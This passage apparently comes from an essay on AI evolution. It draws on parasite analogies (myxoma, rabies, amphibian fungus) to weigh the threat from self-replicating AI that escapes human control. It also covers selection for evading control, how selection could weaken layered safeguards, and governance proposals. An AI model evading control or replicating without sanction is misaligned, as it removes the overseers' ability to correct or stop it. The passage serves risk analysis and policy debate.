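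Something like this happened after Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Within a few years, less lethal strains had become the most common, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pass the virus on. These strains still killed about 70 to 95 per cent of infected rabbits. As the rabbits evolved resistance, some later strains became more virulent again.

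Harming its host can also help a parasite spread. Rabies nearly always kills once symptoms appear, but it first makes some animals aggressive, and their bites transmit the virus. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research uses rabies to show that an organism without intelligence can manipulate an intelligent one. Parasites can also drive a host species extinct if they have other hosts. Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked a fungal disease to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. The fungus can persist on more tolerant species after killing off a vulnerable one.

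The model of human and AI populations supports the earlier point that the comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI systems need humans. If AI lineages can't restore themselves after shocks, a shrinking human population makes them more fragile, and they can't drive humans to extinction. If AI systems can maintain themselves, they are more like competitors than parasites, and a competitor can survive without its rival. Humans, for example, helped to drive many large animals to extinction. Boudry accepts this exception but argues that escaped AI systems would also have to compete with domesticated ones working for people. This argument depends on the domesticated systems staying loyal and capable enough.

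### Policies

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask how people could govern AI systems that evolve. Rana and Singh describe the regulators' task as controlling replication and heredity and reshaping selection. Limits on replication matter most if imperfect control selects for evasion, because systems that can't copy themselves can't multiply by evading control. But if near-perfect control selects most strongly for evasion, regulators would also have to monitor how systems behave after release, as Ofria eventually did.

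Hendrycks recommends combining better training objectives, checks inside the AI system, and institutions that restrain it, because each has weaknesses that another may cover. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous systems, one in 1,000 dangerous systems gets past all three. Selection would gradually weaken this protection if developers kept building on the systems that passed, because any dangerous systems among them would be ones that all three safeguards had missed.

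Lo and Zhao want institutions that can identify helpful systems and direct resources to them, and they want these in place before AI becomes more autonomous. On this view, good behaviour must remain advantageous after the penalties for bad behaviour end, so penalties alone are not enough.

Boudry would rely more on ordinary breeding and on domesticated AI that can hunt down escaped systems. He objects to precaution as a general rule, but notes that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, allows an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

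Both sides of the exchange in PNAS support preventing the release of self-replicating agents, because both expect uncontrolled selection among such agents to be dangerous. Their agreement does not depend on whether today's market already resembles natural selection in the wild.
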